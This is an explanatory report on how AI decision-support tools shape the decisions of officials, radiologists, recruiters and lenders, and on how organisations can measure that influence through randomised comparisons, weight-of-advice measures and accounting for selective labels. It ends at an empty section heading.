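# How AI systems change the human decisions around them, and how organisations can assess and document it

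## What it means for an AI system to shape a human decision

Decision support means an AI or other automated system whose output a person uses to make a decision. Radiologists use such systems to read scans, recruiters use them to rank applicants, and caseworkers use them to select benefit claims for checking. The decision-maker is the person who makes or signs the decision. The recommendation is whatever the system shows that person about a case, such as a score, a rank, a flag, a draft or a proposed outcome. The system's influence is the difference between the decision the person makes with it and the one they would have made without it.

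A signature on a file does not show how large that difference was. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (EDPS, 2025), a briefing from the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, lists the belief that automation does not affect human judgment as a mistaken assumption. By the time a person sees a recommendation, the system has already selected which data count and drawn inferences from them, so the person starts with a narrower view of the case. This influence is not bad in itself, because an organisation that buys a good system wants its staff to decide some cases differently.

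### One claim, three stages

In a fictional benefits office, a tool gives every new claim a score from 0 to 100 and flags those at 70 or above. An official opens each flagged claim and either pays it or sends it for investigation, which delays payment for weeks. One claim, which scores 74, is from a part-time cleaner who declared £320 of earnings for March, while tax records show £640. The claim is correct because the office counts wages for the month of the work, and the employer paid February's wages late, in March. A payslip on page six of the file shows the late payment.

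The nearest British counterpart, a model run by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), works a little differently. It assesses requests for an advance, a payment to support new claimants until their first benefit money arrives. The model sends high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them, according to DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. DWP told an MP in October 2026 that it uses no AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

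At the design stage, long before the cleaner applied, people at the fictional office or its supplier decided what the tool predicts, from which data, with which threshold, and what appears on the screen. The predicted outcome could be fraud, any wrong payment, or a refusal by a past official, and these are different things. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that the official error rate in SNAP, the American food assistance programme, covers underpayments as well as overpayments, and that most errors are unintentional. A tool that predicts errors of that kind and labels them "fraud risk" would mislead an official before they opened the file. The threshold matters just as much to the cleaner, because at 80 instead of 70, the office would have paid the claim without anyone looking at it.

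The screen can affect an official's decision even when the model and the threshold stay the same. Suppose one version shows a red "74: high risk" above the file, while another presents the claim as an ordinary review with no score. An official who has seen the red number may well take the earnings gap as confirmation and stop reading; one who has not is more likely to get to page six. DWP chose something close to the plainer version. Its employees see no risk rating, are not told that the model picked the case, and also receive requests from a control group, a precaution that DWP describes as a guard against human bias. An audit of the model alone would miss the difference between the two screens. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) criticises algorithm audits in general for varying the inputs and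 observing the outputs but leaving out the interface through which people see those outputs.

The rationale stage covers the recorded reasons for adopting the system and for each decision it informs. The business case may have promised to recover overpayments or to spare honest claimants a wait, and the same tool can succeed at one and fail at the other. Financial pressure makes the choice between such aims matter more. Under a new US law, most states with SNAP error rates of at least 6% will eventually pay part of the benefit bill, and the national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. One financial executive quoted by Blake points out that a state could also cut its spending by making benefits harder for eligible people to get. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that organisations should record a system's aim and justification because problems often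 start outside the model, in the purpose it serves and the assumptions around it.

Requiring reasons for individual decisions can influence the official more directly. Suppose the office demands a written explanation from anyone who rejects a flag but not from anyone who accepts it. The official can then investigate the cleaner with one click, but must write a paragraph to pay the cleaner. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports from internal documents that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has such a rule for IPIC, a tool that recommends immigration cases for action. In a document from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office responds that staff consider every recommendation and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Even if that is true, rejecting a recommendation still takes more work than accepting one. The rule also makes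 decisions harder to review. Lawyers whom Privacy International quoted in connection with a later complaint had seen acceptances with no reasons at all, which leaves a reviewer unable to tell whether the official considered the recommendation or accepted it automatically.

Experimental evidence supports the worry about effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the figures, errors included. Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through than the half who only had to mark errors. Justifying oneself to a manager is a different task from typing a number, but if anything it looks more burdensome.

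The implementation stage comes next and covers the conditions of daily use: training, time per case, targets, feedback, review, and the rules for overrides (decisions that depart from the recommendation). If the official's time per claim is cut from twenty minutes to six, the payslip probably goes unread, though the score is still 74. Rules on overrides can have the same effect as a shorter time limit. In Poland's former system for profiling job seekers, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued welfare debts from mismatched income data, performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy. EDPS uses both cases to show how staff with formal authority over a system can end up not exercising it. In its later checklist, EDPS (2026) accordingly treats the effectiveness of oversight as dependent on how organisations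 design it and carry it out.

### How people respond to a recommendation

Psychologists have several names for what may happen to the official, and the names overlap.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. For example, an official might read a cleaner's payslip that contradicts a tool's output, but still send the cleaner for investigation because the official assumes the tool must have picked something up.

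Complacency is a failure to watch the system closely enough, usually because the user assumes that all is well. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) note in *Computer Says No* that it can also occur when a system gives no advice but should. For example, an official who is supposed to spot-check unflagged claims stops opening them and misses a forged tenancy agreement.

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgment to move towards the first piece of information they see. For example, an official who would have estimated an overpayment at £100 estimates it at £250 after seeing £400 on the screen.

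Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use a system even when it would help, and it tends to grow after people see the system make a mistake. For example, the official who learned the truth about the cleaner then approves the next ten flagged claims without checking them, and two are fraudulent.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an AI's advice changed pathologists' judgements. In the study, 28 trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The study counted automation bias only when an expert gave up a correct first answer to follow wrong advice, and found a rate of about 7%. The AI's estimate carried nearly as much weight in the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and more under a time limit. Yet the experts performed better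 overall with the AI than without it. Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent, but it did make them worse. Earlier research on time pressure is mixed, and some studies found that people in a hurry rely on automation less.

Not all of that weight is bias. If advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, giving it half the weight is roughly rational, as Rosbach and colleagues observe, and people on average move only about 30% of the way towards advice. A shift towards the recommendation is evidence of influence, but calling it an error requires knowing that the recommendation was wrong. Over-reliance therefore means following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one.

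The same office can suffer from both. The French data protection authority warns that human intervention can make a system's results worse, whether people accept its output blindly or reject it on principle (CNIL, 2024). The strength and duration of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people expect to answer for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People also differ. In the emissions experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors than those who liked it. In *Bias in the Loop*, a study of American fraud examiners, Ugale (2026) treats such tendencies as predictable features of decisions under pressure and wants agencies to test how examiners use a tool as well as how accurate it is.

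### When decisions become training data

If the office later retrains its tool on past outcomes, the official's decision about the cleaner becomes one of the examples the next version learns from, which creates a feedback loop. The Guardian's diagram of the British system, *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), shows this loop in six steps, the last of which feeds the outcome of the human review back into the algorithm.

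The loop can go wrong when the tool influences which claims are investigated. Suppose the fictional office receives 2,000 claims from self-employed people and 2,000 from employees, and 5% of each group are fraudulent. The tool flags 400 of the self-employed and 100 of the employees, but does no better than chance within each group. Perfect investigators would find 20 frauds among the self-employed and 5 among the employees. If every uninvestigated claim is labelled honest in the retraining data, the self-employed will appear four times as fraudulent as the employees (1% against 0.25%), only because the office investigated them four times as often. The next version of the tool will tend to flag more of them.

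Training only on investigated claims would remove that distortion in this simple case, since 20 out of 400 and 5 out of 100 are both 5%, but it would not remove the flag's effect on the official. If the red number leads officials to wrongly record fraud in one in ten of the honest claims they review, the 400 self-employed claims would produce 38 false findings in addition to the 20 true ones. The tool's apparent success rate would rise from 5% to 14.5%, entirely because of its influence on officials.

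DWP's arrangements could help with both problems. Hiding the rating should reduce its influence on the employee, and the control group supplies outcomes for requests that the model did not choose. But DWP still judges the model against human decisions, since its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if an employee then denies payment. By that measure, DWP found that the model referred some age groups more often even though those referrals were less often correct, and it decided to retrain the model. Outsiders cannot check whether the control cases enter the training data, because DWP has withheld the description of those data under freedom of information law.

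### Influence, benefit and responsibility

People who argue about a system like the office's tool often treat three questions as one: whether it changed the decision, whether the change was an improvement, and who is responsible for the result.

Measuring influence means comparing an official's decision with the one the same official would have made without the recommendation. An organisation can approximate this comparison by randomly showing the recommendation in some cases and withholding it in others, by asking officials for their own view before they see it, or by running the system in shadow mode, which means storing its recommendations without showing them to anyone who decides. The agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the recommendation, is much easier to collect but provides much weaker evidence. If officials agree with 95% of flags, the tool may be influencing them,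 or the flagged claims may be so plainly irregular that anyone would have investigated them. Interviews can help explain why an official went along with a flag, but people are not good at judging what they would have done without it.

Showing a benefit also requires a standard for the right answer that does not come from the decision itself. That could be a panel of experts who have not seen the score, evidence that turns up later, or a full audit of a random sample that includes claims the office paid. The emissions experiment had such a standard. The extra work made participants accept more errors, but it also stopped them from "correcting" figures that were right. Measuring only the missed errors would have made the rule look harmful, but overall accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the gap disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors.

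Claims of benefit for real systems are often narrow. DWP reports that its model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding risky requests. This is decent evidence that the model picks better than chance, since the employees do not know which requests it picked. It does not show whether their refusals were right, or how the model compares with the face-to-face appointments it helped to replace. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that DWP's top civil servant told MPs the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through around 7,000 requests that staff refused after review. Those refusals also show that a model can influence decisions even when employees judge each request without seeing its score, because it selects requests for them to review.

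Responsibility depends on law, on authority inside the organisation and on who could have acted differently, so an experiment cannot measure it. In the fictional office, the official signed, but a manager set the six minutes, a director approved the business case, and a supplier chose what to call fraud. Adensamer and colleagues describe how staff can keep full responsibility for decisions while having less practical say in them. They argue that an employee who can neither question a system nor counteract it cannot carry the ultimate responsibility for its results, and they use the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where nobody has settled who does. Such a vacuum can increase the system's influence, because people who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly and rely less on the system.

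## How influence is defined and measured

Each claim in the fictional benefits office has two potential decisions, the one an official would make after seeing the tool's output and the one the same official would make without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, write these as D(1) and D(0), where (1) means the official sees the output and (0) means they don't. If an investigation counts as 1 and a payment as 0, the tool's influence on a claim is D(1) − D(0). This is +1 when the tool turns a payment into an investigation, −1 when it turns an investigation into a payment, and 0 when it doesn't change the decision.

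Nobody observes both D(1) and D(0) for the same decision. Once the official has seen the red 74 and sent the cleaner's claim for investigation, D(1) is on file, but D(0) can no longer be observed because the official cannot unsee the score. A colleague could judge the claim without the score, but the colleague has different habits, so the result would not be the official's D(0). D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, contrasts people with software on this point. A developer can run a model on last year's loan applications to see what it would have recommended, but cannot rerun last year's loan officers, who may also have relied on impressions that nobody recorded.

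Researchers come closest to measuring influence by asking people for an answer first, then showing them the AI's recommendation and letting them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this design in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. The design yields a switching rate, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the recommendation. But committing to an answer first may change how people respond to the recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites two studies in which people followed recommendations more when they saw them at the outset than after giving a provisional judgment. The switching rate would therefore probably understate influence in an office where staff see the AI's score first. It can also overstate influence, by counting changes that people would have made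 on a second look without the AI.

Comparing groups of claims does not require a first answer. Suppose the office shows the output for a random half of claims and stores it unseen for the rest. Apart from that, the two halves differ only by chance, so the office can estimate the average of D(1) and the average of D(0) without knowing both for any single claim.

This works only if the output on one claim doesn't affect decisions on other claims. An official who sees flags all morning may start looking for earnings gaps in the afternoon's unscored claims. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports a hint of such spillover in decisions about detaining defendants, though the evidence is described as far from conclusive. When more cases came with a recommendation, agreement tended to be a little higher on those cases (a correlation of 0.26) and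 a little lower on the rest (−0.18). Assigning officials rather than claims to the two conditions would reduce the problem, but differences between the officials in each group could then affect the comparison.

### When the total hides the change

Suppose the office runs this comparison and the tool flags 30% of claims. Officials who do not see its output investigate 60% of the flagged claims and 20% of the others. Officials who see it investigate 90% and 8%. For every 1,000 claims in each condition, that gives:

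| | Claims | Investigated without the output | Investigated with it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 180 | 270 | +90 |
| Not flagged | 700 | 140 | 56 | −84 |
| All | 1,000 | 320 (32.0%) | 326 (32.6%) | +6 |

A manager who watches only the total would see six extra investigations per 1,000 claims and conclude that the tool does almost nothing.

The agreement rate is very different. Officials agree with the tool when they investigate a flagged claim or pay an unflagged one. Even without seeing its output, they agree with it on 180 + 560 = 740 claims, or 74%. The rate rises to 91.4% when they see the output (270 + 644 = 914 claims).

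Counting flagged and unflagged claims separately shows how many decisions changed. Of every 1,000 claims, at least 90 flagged claims went from payment to investigation, and at least 84 unflagged claims went from investigation to payment. The total number of investigations barely changed, but at least 174 people (17.4%) got a different decision.

The 17.4% is a lower bound, because decisions can change in both directions within each group and the net change hides this. Suppose the red number irritates some officials, who pay 20 flagged claims that they would otherwise have investigated. To reach 270 investigations, the tool must then have turned 110 payments into investigations, so 130 flagged decisions have changed instead of 90. Each decision that moves away from the recommendation adds two to the count, because another decision must move towards it to produce the same total. The 17.4% is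 exact only if a flag never leads an official to pay a claim they would have investigated, and the absence of a flag never leads one to investigate a claim they would have paid.

The share of decisions the tool changed also has an upper limit. Officials who see the output depart from it on only 86 claims, the 30 flagged ones they pay and the 56 unflagged ones they investigate. If the tool had caused all of those departures, it would have changed 174 + (2 × 86) = 346 decisions, or 34.6%. The true share is between 17.4% and 34.6%, and a larger trial of the same kind would not narrow that range.

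The missing quantity is the overlap between the two sets of decisions. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives the switching rate as the sum of two rates (how often the person is right alone, and how often with the AI) minus twice the rate at which both are right. Similarly, the switching rate for investigations of flagged claims is 60% plus 90% minus twice the share that officials would investigate with or without the AI, which a randomised comparison cannot measure. Splitting the claims by recorded features can raise the minimum share of decisions known to have changed. The totals alone show that at least 0.6% changed, and splitting by flag raises that minimum to 17.4%. A further split by type of claim would raise it again if officials moved in opposite directions on different types.

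Agreement with the tool also rose by 17.4 points, but only because officials moved towards the tool's output on both flagged and unflagged claims. If seeing the flag had instead cut the share of flagged claims investigated from 60% to 50%, agreement would have risen by only 5.4 points, even though at least 11.4% of decisions would have changed.

An office may also want to know how often officials follow the output when they would otherwise have disagreed with it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates this by dividing the actual change in decisions by the largest possible change. Officials without the output paid 120 of the 300 flagged claims, and the output reversed a net 90 of those payments, so the acceptance rate is 90 out of 120, or 75%. For unflagged claims it is 84 out of 140, or 60%. The paper calculates the rate for each case and sets it to zero wherever people moved away from the advice,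 which hides their resistance.

Changes to individual decisions can also cancel out in real workplaces. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, doctors adjusted 57% of their treatment decisions for one group of patients and 47% for another, yet most tests found no significant effect of AI on the overall distribution of decisions. The tests were small, so they could easily have missed a real shift in the average.

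### Weight of advice

Many decisions are amounts, and for these the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

An official who moves from £100 to £250 after seeing advice of £400 has gone half of the way, so the weight of advice is (250 − 100) / (400 − 100) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that they ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it in full. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* and found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. How an office introduces its tool to staff may therefore matter as much as the tool's quality.

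The formula is undefined when the official already agrees with the tool, because the denominator is zero. Researchers usually drop such cases, as *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* does, although matching advice may well make a person more confident and quicker to close the file. When the official and the tool nearly agree, a small change can shift the weight a lot. An official who starts at £390, sees £400 and ends at £380 gets a weight of −1 for a £10 change. Researchers commonly cut off values below 0 and above 1. Some studies, including *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, instead use absolute differences, which count a move away from the advice as a move towards it.

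The average weight people give to advice can also hide how they use it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or from someone who ignores it 70% of the time and copies it the other 30%. The person who copies needs a reason to check the advice, while the one who always moves partway may need no intervention. A histogram of the weights distinguishes the two patterns.

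The method of averaging can also change the measured influence. Suppose an official moves £240 towards advice that is £300 away, but doesn't move towards advice that is £20 away. The weights are 0.8 and 0, and their mean is 0.4. A regression that pools both cases gives about 0.8, because the larger gap counts for much more. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the pooled method ranked a company's AI first, at 0.65, against 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert. Averaging within and then across participants ranked it last, at 0.38, against 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. The averaged version also left out small gaps and cut off extreme values. An organisation that chooses its formula after seeing the results can choose whichever one supports the conclusion it prefers.

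### Whether the influence helped

Influence helps when it replaces a wrong decision with a right one, so an assessor needs to know what the official would have done, what the tool recommended, and what was true. Suppose the official would have investigated the honest cleaner anyway. Older measures count the decision as over-reliance because it matched a wrong flag. Newer measures, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of their 22 studies, cover only cases where the person and the tool first disagreed, so they leave this one out. They measure how often people give up a wrong answer for right advice, and how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice. They fit the definition of influence better, because a flag that didn't change the decision did no harm.

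Often, though, the true outcome is unknown for a large share of cases, and the decision itself determines which ones. D'Amour ran into this problem as a graduate student advising a lender. The lender had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved, so nobody could tell whether the applicants they had refused but an AI would have accepted were good risks. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, after the paper *The Selective Labels Problem*, which describes the same gap in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. In the benefits office, the outcome is missing for the claims that are paid, because staff learn whether a claim was fraudulent only if they investigate it.

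So the office cannot know how much fraud its officials miss, with or without the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that a randomised comparison can still show the difference in error rates. Suppose that, for every 1,000 claims, officials without the output investigate 320 and find 40 frauds, while officials with it investigate 326 and find 44. Because the claims were assigned at random, both groups contain the same amount of fraud, apart from chance differences. Officials who saw the output therefore missed four fewer frauds, whether the number missed fell from 10 to 6 or from 100 to 96. They also investigated 282 honest claimants instead of 280. Total errors fell by two, but if a needless investigation is more than twice as bad as a missed fraud, the tool made things worse. The data cannot show how much worse one error is than the other, and the two kinds of error affect different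 people.

The proof assumes that the output affects the recorded result only through the decision to investigate. If the office lets investigators see the score, it may also affect what they record, and that effect alone could account for the four extra frauds.

Judging the tool on its own is harder, because officials did not follow some of its recommendations. In the example, officials who saw the output still paid 30 flagged claims per 1,000. A tool that decided alone would have been right about all 30 if they were fraudulent and wrong about all 30 if they were honest. Its error rate could therefore be anywhere from three percentage points lower than the officials' to three points higher. Combining the results from both groups of officials can narrow this range, but reaching a single figure requires further assumptions.

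Past records without any randomisation need still stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the ones with known outcomes are representative, and that every kind of case had some chance of a known outcome. The first assumption is doubtful here because a convincing phone call that nobody logged may have led the official to pay a claim. The second is doubtful because, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes, cases that people find very easy may never have a known outcome. If officials always pay claims from pensioners, nobody can tell from old files how many of those claims were fraudulent.

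### Two theories of why people follow advice

On the simplest theory, a recommendation is evidence. The official combines it with what is in the file, estimates the chance of fraud, and picks the decision with the lower expected loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for needlessly investigating an honest claimant and 4 for paying a fraudulent claim. The official should then pay whenever the chance of fraud is at most 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. A flag may raise the official's estimate for the cleaner from 5% to 15%, but the official still pays.

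McLaughlin and Spiess add a penalty that applies only when people go against the recommendation and turn out to be wrong. If the cleaner's claim proves fraudulent, a manager may blame the official more for having paid it despite a red flag. Suppose the prospect of this blame adds 5 to the cost of the error. The official now pays only if the chance of fraud is at most 1 / (1 + 4 + 5), or 10%, so at 15% they send the cleaner for investigation. The flag has changed the official's preferences as well as their beliefs. McLaughlin and Spiess call these preferences recommendation-dependent.

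Both theories predict that officials will follow flags, so a high agreement rate is consistent with either. Their predictions differ when the office changes who answers for mistakes. If managers stop reviewing overrides while the tool's accuracy stays the same, officials who fear blame should override more often, whereas those who treat flags purely as evidence have no reason to change. Fear of blame should also matter most in uncertain cases, because an official who is sure that the cleaner is honest does not expect to be blamed for a mistake.

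The theories also disagree about whether advice can do harm. A recommendation is at worst useless to someone who understands it correctly and treats it only as evidence. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that it can be worse than no recommendation when officials can be blamed for rejecting it, because they may then ignore information that only they have. An office might therefore make better decisions by hiding scores in borderline cases, where the score carries little information but still creates a default. The model also implies that, under some regularity conditions, a tool should less often issue the recommendation that people are afraid to reject.

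Harm from advice would not prove the blame theory, because people who overestimate a tool's accuracy can also be made worse off by it. A cleaner test would keep the tool and its stated accuracy fixed and vary only the consequences of being wrong, but McLaughlin and Spiess do not run one. They support their premise with examples, such as the doctor who must show after an injury that they followed accepted practice, and they note that blame is probably lopsided. For example, a judge who jails a harmless defendant seldom hears about it, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released. They also show that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more than equal gains, produces the same behaviour if people treat the recommendation as their reference point. If loss aversion is the cause, officials might keep deferring after the audits stop.

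The rule that officials must explain rejected flags fits a variant of the model in which any departure from the tool's recommendation burdens the official, whether or not it proves wrong. An official may then investigate a cleaner they know to be honest, just to avoid writing the explanation. But pressure to follow the tool could bring decisions closer to what the office wants if officials were already, by the office's standards, too reluctant to investigate.

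### Values that shift unnoticed

Both theories assume that the official's own values stay fixed. But after a year of flags, an official who once saw a month's delay for an honest claimant as serious harm might see it as routine. In the example, halving the weight the official gives to the harm of a needless investigation lowers the threshold from 20% to about 11%, nearly the same as the fear of blame did. Removing the tool would reveal the difference, because the official would no longer fear contradicting it but would keep the new values.

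In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that such shifts threaten a professional's autonomy. They hold that a value is a person's own only if the person can notice when it changes, because otherwise they cannot judge whether the change fits their deeper commitments. They cite evidence that AI can influence people without their noticing. In one experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. In another, a writing assistant with a slanted view of social media shifted its users' stated opinions, and only 10% of those who shared the slant detected it, compared with 30% of those who did not. Buijsman and colleagues infer that small shifts could accumulate over years of use until a professional acts on values they never chose. They consider this worse than losing a skill, which practice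 can restore, because a person whose values have changed may not realise that anything needs repair.

The best reply is that professionals have always absorbed values this way. New officials learn what counts as a suspicious claim from colleagues, managers and forms, mostly without noticing, and few people would say that this makes their professional values any less their own. If unnoticed influence were enough to make a value inauthentic, hardly any professional would have authentic values, so anyone making the argument has to explain why influence from AI is different. The evidence also doesn't fully support the conclusion. The image experiment measured errors rather than values, on a single unaided task, and Buijsman and colleagues only "postulate" the long-term accumulation. They also accept that some loss of autonomy is harmless, as when a programmer who relies on an AI assistant writes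 better software with it.

The reply answers the claim that decision support makes professionals inauthentic, but it does less to remove the practical worry, because colleagues disagree with one another and a single tool can push every official in the same direction. If officials have absorbed the tool's standards, they will also apply them to claims without a score, so D(0) will drift towards D(1). A randomised comparison begun a year after launch will then show little influence, even though the tool has greatly changed how officials decide. An office could detect the drift by giving officials the same unscored test claims before launch and a year later, and comparing the results with those from the same test in an office that never had the tool.

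## Laboratory and online experiments

Researchers can add wrong AI flags to invented or archived cases and count how often participants follow them, because nobody's payment or treatment depends on the answer. A benefits office cannot do this with real claims. Researchers can also show participants the same case with and without an explanation to find out what the explanation changes.

### Wrong advice in medicine

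In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

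These gaps are very large, but they don't measure the AI's influence, because nobody read the mammograms without it. The researchers acknowledged this, according to Diagnostic Imaging. An inexperienced radiologist might have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, in which case the right suggestions helped and the wrong ones caused only part of the gap. The 12 mammograms may also have been harder than the rest.

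*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the same readers' performance with and without a commercial tool. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided, then read them again six weeks later with the tool, which marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, but this small change seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in sensitivity.

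Readers correctly left alone 21% of the 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked when they read unaided, and 39% when they saw the marks. Had they simply followed the tool, they would have recalled more of these women for further tests. A mark with a low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided. Only two did so after the tool had marked it three times, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. But readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would lower the share of cancers they recalled and raise the share of healthy cases they left alone. The study cannot rule this out because everyone read unaided first.

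The researchers advise vendors to set thresholds so that the tool misses fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. They also want vendors to avoid adding prompts, because median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. With the same model, these aims conflict, because lowering the threshold to catch more cancers also adds prompts.

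Current language models produce a similar mixture of help and harm. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026) compared 736 answers that 46 physicians gave unaided and then with a model's advice. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the advice. Physicians who had been wrong adopted right advice 64.3% of the time, but those who had been right kept their answer only 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong. Accuracy still rose overall because cases where the model was right and the physician wrong were more common than the reverse.

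An experiment that over-represents an AI tool's mistakes measures how people respond to those mistakes, but gives little evidence about whether the tool helps overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports that radiologists were more accurate on average with a commercial mammography tool, in a test using mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer.

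### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Organisations often rely on a person to catch a tool's discrimination. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard with 528 American adults from an online panel, who were not professional recruiters. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants chose without AI for the first job. For the next three, in random order, they saw recommendations that were even-handed, moderately biased or extremely biased. In the extreme version, the tool recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

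For high-status jobs, participants chose two White candidates and one other 49.3% of the time without AI. This rose to 90.4% when the tool recommended only White candidates and fell to 9.3% when it recommended only the others. Participants could choose at most two White candidates, so the 90.4% is not White candidates' share of the interviews. Without AI, each qualified candidate had about a 75% chance of an interview. When the tool recommended only White candidates, the chance rose to about 95% for each qualified White candidate and fell to about 55% for each of the others.

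The moderate bias imitated the preferences that Wilson and colleagues had measured in real language models. Participants reproduced it almost exactly, choosing mostly White candidates for high-status jobs 75% of the time when the tool favoured them 74% of the time. Even participants who called the tool's recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by 49% on average when its extreme bias went against common stereotypes about race and status, but by only 4% when it matched them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the bias was easier to notice when it matched the stereotypes.

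They also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates instead of afterwards. The test is a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status. These participants' choices followed stereotypes about 13% less, but no comparison between individual conditions was statistically significant. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices, so if the test helped, it may have done so just by making them think about bias.

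The equal résumés isolate the effect of the tool's recommendation, but they also make the recommendation unusually influential. A participant choosing three of four equally good candidates needs some way to leave one out, and can follow the tool without selecting a worse candidate. The result is good evidence that a biased tool determines choices between closely matched candidates, but weaker evidence that people would follow its recommendation to pass over a clearly better one.

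*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) studied choices between applicants with visible differences. The researchers worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, and recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. One group decided alone, another saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "fair" AI that left both out. Leaving out gender and nationality reduced the lending model's accuracy from 91.7%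 to 84.5%.

The professionals followed the AI very little. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with roughly 50% if they had ignored the AI. They followed the fair version no more than the generic one, although the instructions warned them that relying on the generic version might lead them to discriminate. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either version.

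This weak influence still changed whom the professionals favoured. When deciding alone, they preferred women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer preferred women but still preferred Germans. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they preferred men. An organisation that saw only the low rate of agreement might have concluded that its staff were resisting the generic AI's bias, even though the tool had reversed their own gender preference.

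These professionals may have followed their tool much less than Wilson's participants followed theirs because they had money at stake, had real differences to weigh, and had written down their own preferences before seeing any applicants. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so the contrast does not show that professional experience protects people from a tool's influence. Both experiments support the European Commission's (2025) more limited conclusion that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

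### Advice before or after a first judgement

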